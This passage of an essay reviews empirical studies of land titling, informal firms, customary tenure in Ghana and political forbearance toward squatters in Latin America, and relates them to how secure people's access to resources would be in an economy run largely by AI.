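*Property rights and investment in urban slums* (Field, 2005) found that the rate of home renovation also rose by more than two-thirds among Peruvians who received titles, and that families paid for most of this work without credit. Field and Máximo Torero later found that titles helped people get loans from public lenders, but not from private banks.

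In both countries, the evidence supported the older argument more than de Soto's. Titles encouraged people to improve their property but didn't turn it into business capital. If paid work disappeared, so would one of the benefits Field measured, the freedom to leave the house for a job. Some of the gain from schooling would go too, because Galiani and Schargrodsky value it partly by the higher wages that educated Argentines earn. Better walls and the ability to turn away relatives who want to move in would be worth as much as before.

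### How families lose a title they have won

A title also has to outlast its first holder. Galiani and Schargrodsky (2016), in *The Deregularization of Land Titles*, returned to the Buenos Aires neighbourhoods in late 2010 and asked about 368 plots whose squatters had been offered titles. On 28.8% of them, the legal owner was no longer the person residents considered the real owner.

The titles had gone out of date without any repeal, because owners had died, divorced or sold and most of the new owners hadn't registered the change. Families had completed the legal process in only ten of 72 transfers after a death and six of 23 after a divorce. Buyers had completed it in 13 of 33 purchases. New squatters had taken over six more plots.

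One resident, Griselda, lived on a plot still in her dead mother-in-law's name. Griselda's husband couldn't afford the inheritance procedure, and the couple couldn't afford a divorce. They had separated because he was violent, but he lived in a room at the back of the same plot and still sometimes hit her. She couldn't evict him, and they couldn't legally divide the land or sell it and split the money.

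These families had fought hard for legal ownership, so they presumably valued it. Galiani and Schargrodsky think the legal costs were too high for people this poor and plots this cheap, especially because a family may have to pay them again after each death or divorce. Molina (2014) reports a similar pattern in urban Peru, where owners register few later transfers and so lose much of the security the title gave them.

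The lesson applies to grants of capital too, because many of the proposed stakes are small. The paperwork needed to inherit a share account worth a few hundred dollars can easily cost more than the account is worth. AI could do most of that paperwork for almost nothing, but it wouldn't remove the government's fees and taxes for recording the transfer or settle a dispute between two heirs.

### Small businesses that stay small

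De Soto expected legal status to help business owners in the same way as homeowners. He argued that the cost of registering holds informal firms back, and that many would grow if the state made registration cheap.

In *Informality and Development* (2014), Rafael La Porta and Andrei Shleifer found that informal firms are typically tiny and far less productive than formal ones, and that their owners have less education. Such firms often carry on for years or decades without growing, and they seldom become formal. Most formal firms were formal from the start. Making registration cheaper brings in few others, because a stall that barely supports its owner can't also pay taxes and the minimum wage. When Suresh de Mel, David McKenzie and Christopher Woodruff offered to repay firms in Sri Lanka the cost of registering, almost none accepted. About half registered when offered roughly two months'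 profit.

People mostly do informal work when they can't find a better way to make a living. CORE Econ describes an Uber driver who used his car to sell vegetables from neighbourhood to neighbourhood during India's lockdown. Informal work can also be hard to leave. The share of working Indian women in agriculture rose from about 44% in 2019 to 58% in 2020 and was still 56% in 2024, long after men had returned to other jobs.

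*Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (Montes-Rojas, Toledo and Rodriguez Repeti, 2026) models whether AI will push more people into informal work. It describes a typical Latin American economy where half of all work is informal. Formal firms use machines, workers and imported AI, while the informal sector uses only labour and makes things people buy locally. Workers can move freely between the two, so both pay the same wage.

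When the price of AI falls by 1%, the effect depends mostly on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms swap workers for AI as AI gets cheaper relative to wages. At an elasticity of 0.8, firms mostly need AI and workers together, and formal employment grows. At 1.5, firms replace workers with AI, and more people end up in the informal sector.

In the main version of the model, the switch comes at an elasticity of about 1.35 rather than exactly 1, because cheaper AI also leads formal firms to produce and invest more. Up to that point, the extra production creates more formal work than AI replaces. Wages rise even at 1.5, because households with more income buy more from informal sellers. All the effects are small, and nobody has directly measured the elasticity for Latin America.

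If the elasticity is high, unemployment insurance may miss the people who most need help, because it covers only formal workers. That warning is useful for the next few years, but the model doesn't apply to an economy where AI does nearly everything, because in it AI never enters the informal sector and people in formal jobs still have wages to spend there. The driver with the vegetables needed customers with money. If nobody earned a wage and robots could deliver vegetables too, he could sell only to shareholders who preferred a human or to people as poor as he was.

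People could still grow food and mend clothes for one another, much as workers in the zone without AI in Restrepo's model carry on as they did before. But in both cases they would need land.

### Whose fallow land is safe

In the Akwapim area of southern Ghana, most farmers hold land without anything like a Western title, yet some are much more secure than others. A paramount chief ultimately controls the land, but decisions about who farms which plot are made by the leaders of each matrilineage, an extended family traced through the mother. Any member of the matrilineage can ask for land. For *The Profits of Power*, Goldstein and Udry (2008) followed about 240 married couples there for two years and interviewed each husband and wife 15 times.

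Farmers almost never lose a plot while they are cultivating it. But maize and cassava exhaust the soil, and after about two years the farmer has to let the plot rest. While it lies fallow, someone else may persuade the lineage that they need it more. Soil scientists recommend six to eight years of rest, but the median plot got only four.

About 18% of the people surveyed held some local office, such as lineage head, elder or chief's spokesman. These officeholders left their land fallow for almost two years longer than other members of their households did, which improved their harvests. Women seldom held office. Their plots earned much less than their husbands', and shorter fallow periods explained the whole difference.

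Office holders might simply have been richer or more patient farmers, so Goldstein and Udry compared plots farmed by the same person. Office holders left land from their own lineage fallow more than two years longer than their other plots. Wealth or patience wouldn't explain that difference. An office therefore protected land mainly where the lineage's politics decided who kept it.

Even the safest group, male office holders on their own lineage's land, had about a 20% chance of losing a plot in each year it lay fallow. For women who held no office and farmed land from another lineage, the chance was above 40%. At those rates, a man in the first group would have about a 26% chance of still holding his plot after six fallow years. A woman in the second group would have less than a 5% chance, so it would have been foolish for her to rest the land properly, even though doing so was good for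 the soil.

In principle, members of a lineage had much the same right to use its land, but their security depended on their standing with the people who decided disputes. Payments and services in an AI-run economy could work the same way, with everyone entitled to a share but people close to whoever allocates it surest of receiving theirs. A legal title doesn't necessarily solve this, because someone still has to rule on disputes over it. Goldstein and Udry think other studies find weaker effects partly because they measure legal rights, which may differ from how secure people are in practice.

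The Ghanaian system also has an advantage over private ownership, because it moves land towards people who need it, whereas a family that can sell its land can end up with none. Rural West Africa has almost no landless class. Goldstein and Udry think this may be why the system has lasted, although they roughly estimate that short fallows cost Ghana just under 1% of its GDP.

The system developed when land was plentiful enough for everyone to rest it as long as the soil needed. Insecure rights did farmers little harm then, but they did serious harm once land became scarce. This fits Hume's point about air and water, and it suggests people may not notice how weak their access is until somebody else wants the same thing.

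### Toleration in return for votes

Street vendors and squatters in Latin America often break the law in full view of the police. The political scientist Alisha Holland thinks politicians often choose not to enforce the law, though another explanation is that poor countries can't afford to. In *Forbearance as Redistribution* (2017), she defines forbearance as leniency towards lawbreaking that is "intentional and revocable". It costs the government almost nothing, and she argues that politicians use it to win the votes of poor people whom they can't or won't help in other ways.

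Her evidence comes from Bogotá, Lima and Santiago. In Lima and Santiago, where each district elects its own mayor, officials acted less often against vendors in districts with more poor voters. The same pattern didn't appear in Bogotá, where the city's mayor appoints the district mayors. If a shortage of police were the only problem, officials should have acted more often where there were more offenders or where they had more officers.

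Forbearance can last for decades, and people build houses and raise children relying on it. But it stops when the politics change. Vendors filled the historic centre of Lima for years until Mayor Alberto Andrade cleared most of them out in the late 1990s. Holland also argues that forbearance can weaken the demand for something better, because squatters who fear eviction may try to be left alone instead of campaigning for public housing.

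Her findings are fairly encouraging for people who would have votes but no work. Vendors and squatters kept their access largely because they could affect elections, and few of them paid much tax. The Buenos Aires land invasion supports the same conclusion. In 1981 only the landowners had valid titles, and they lost the land to families who had none, under a law passed by an elected congress. The landowners' titles got them an offer of compensation and the right to dispute the amount, which some were still doing more than 20 years later.

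The comparison has limits. Latin American cities also needed these people's labour, and nearly three-quarters of the household heads without titles in the Buenos Aires study had jobs. Governments also tolerate informal occupation most readily when nobody powerful wants the space, which is more likely for wasteland and pavements than for a site with a good power connection. And votes protect occupants only while elected politicians decide whom the police remove, and Kulveit and colleagues doubt that politicians would keep that control.

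Besides votes, squatters had their physical presence and organisation. The families in Buenos Aires survived several eviction attempts under the military government, before they could vote. A government has to want the land quite badly to remove 1,800 families, because it needs police and trucks and must be willing to act in front of the neighbours. Automated police would make such removals easier.

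Someone who relies on an AI service lacks even this protection. The company can close the account remotely, as its terms often allow, and the user has nothing to occupy while disputing the closure. The record of squatters therefore makes this kind of access look more secure than it is. It is a better guide to things a family can physically hold, such as a house, a vegetable plot or a model stored on its own computer.
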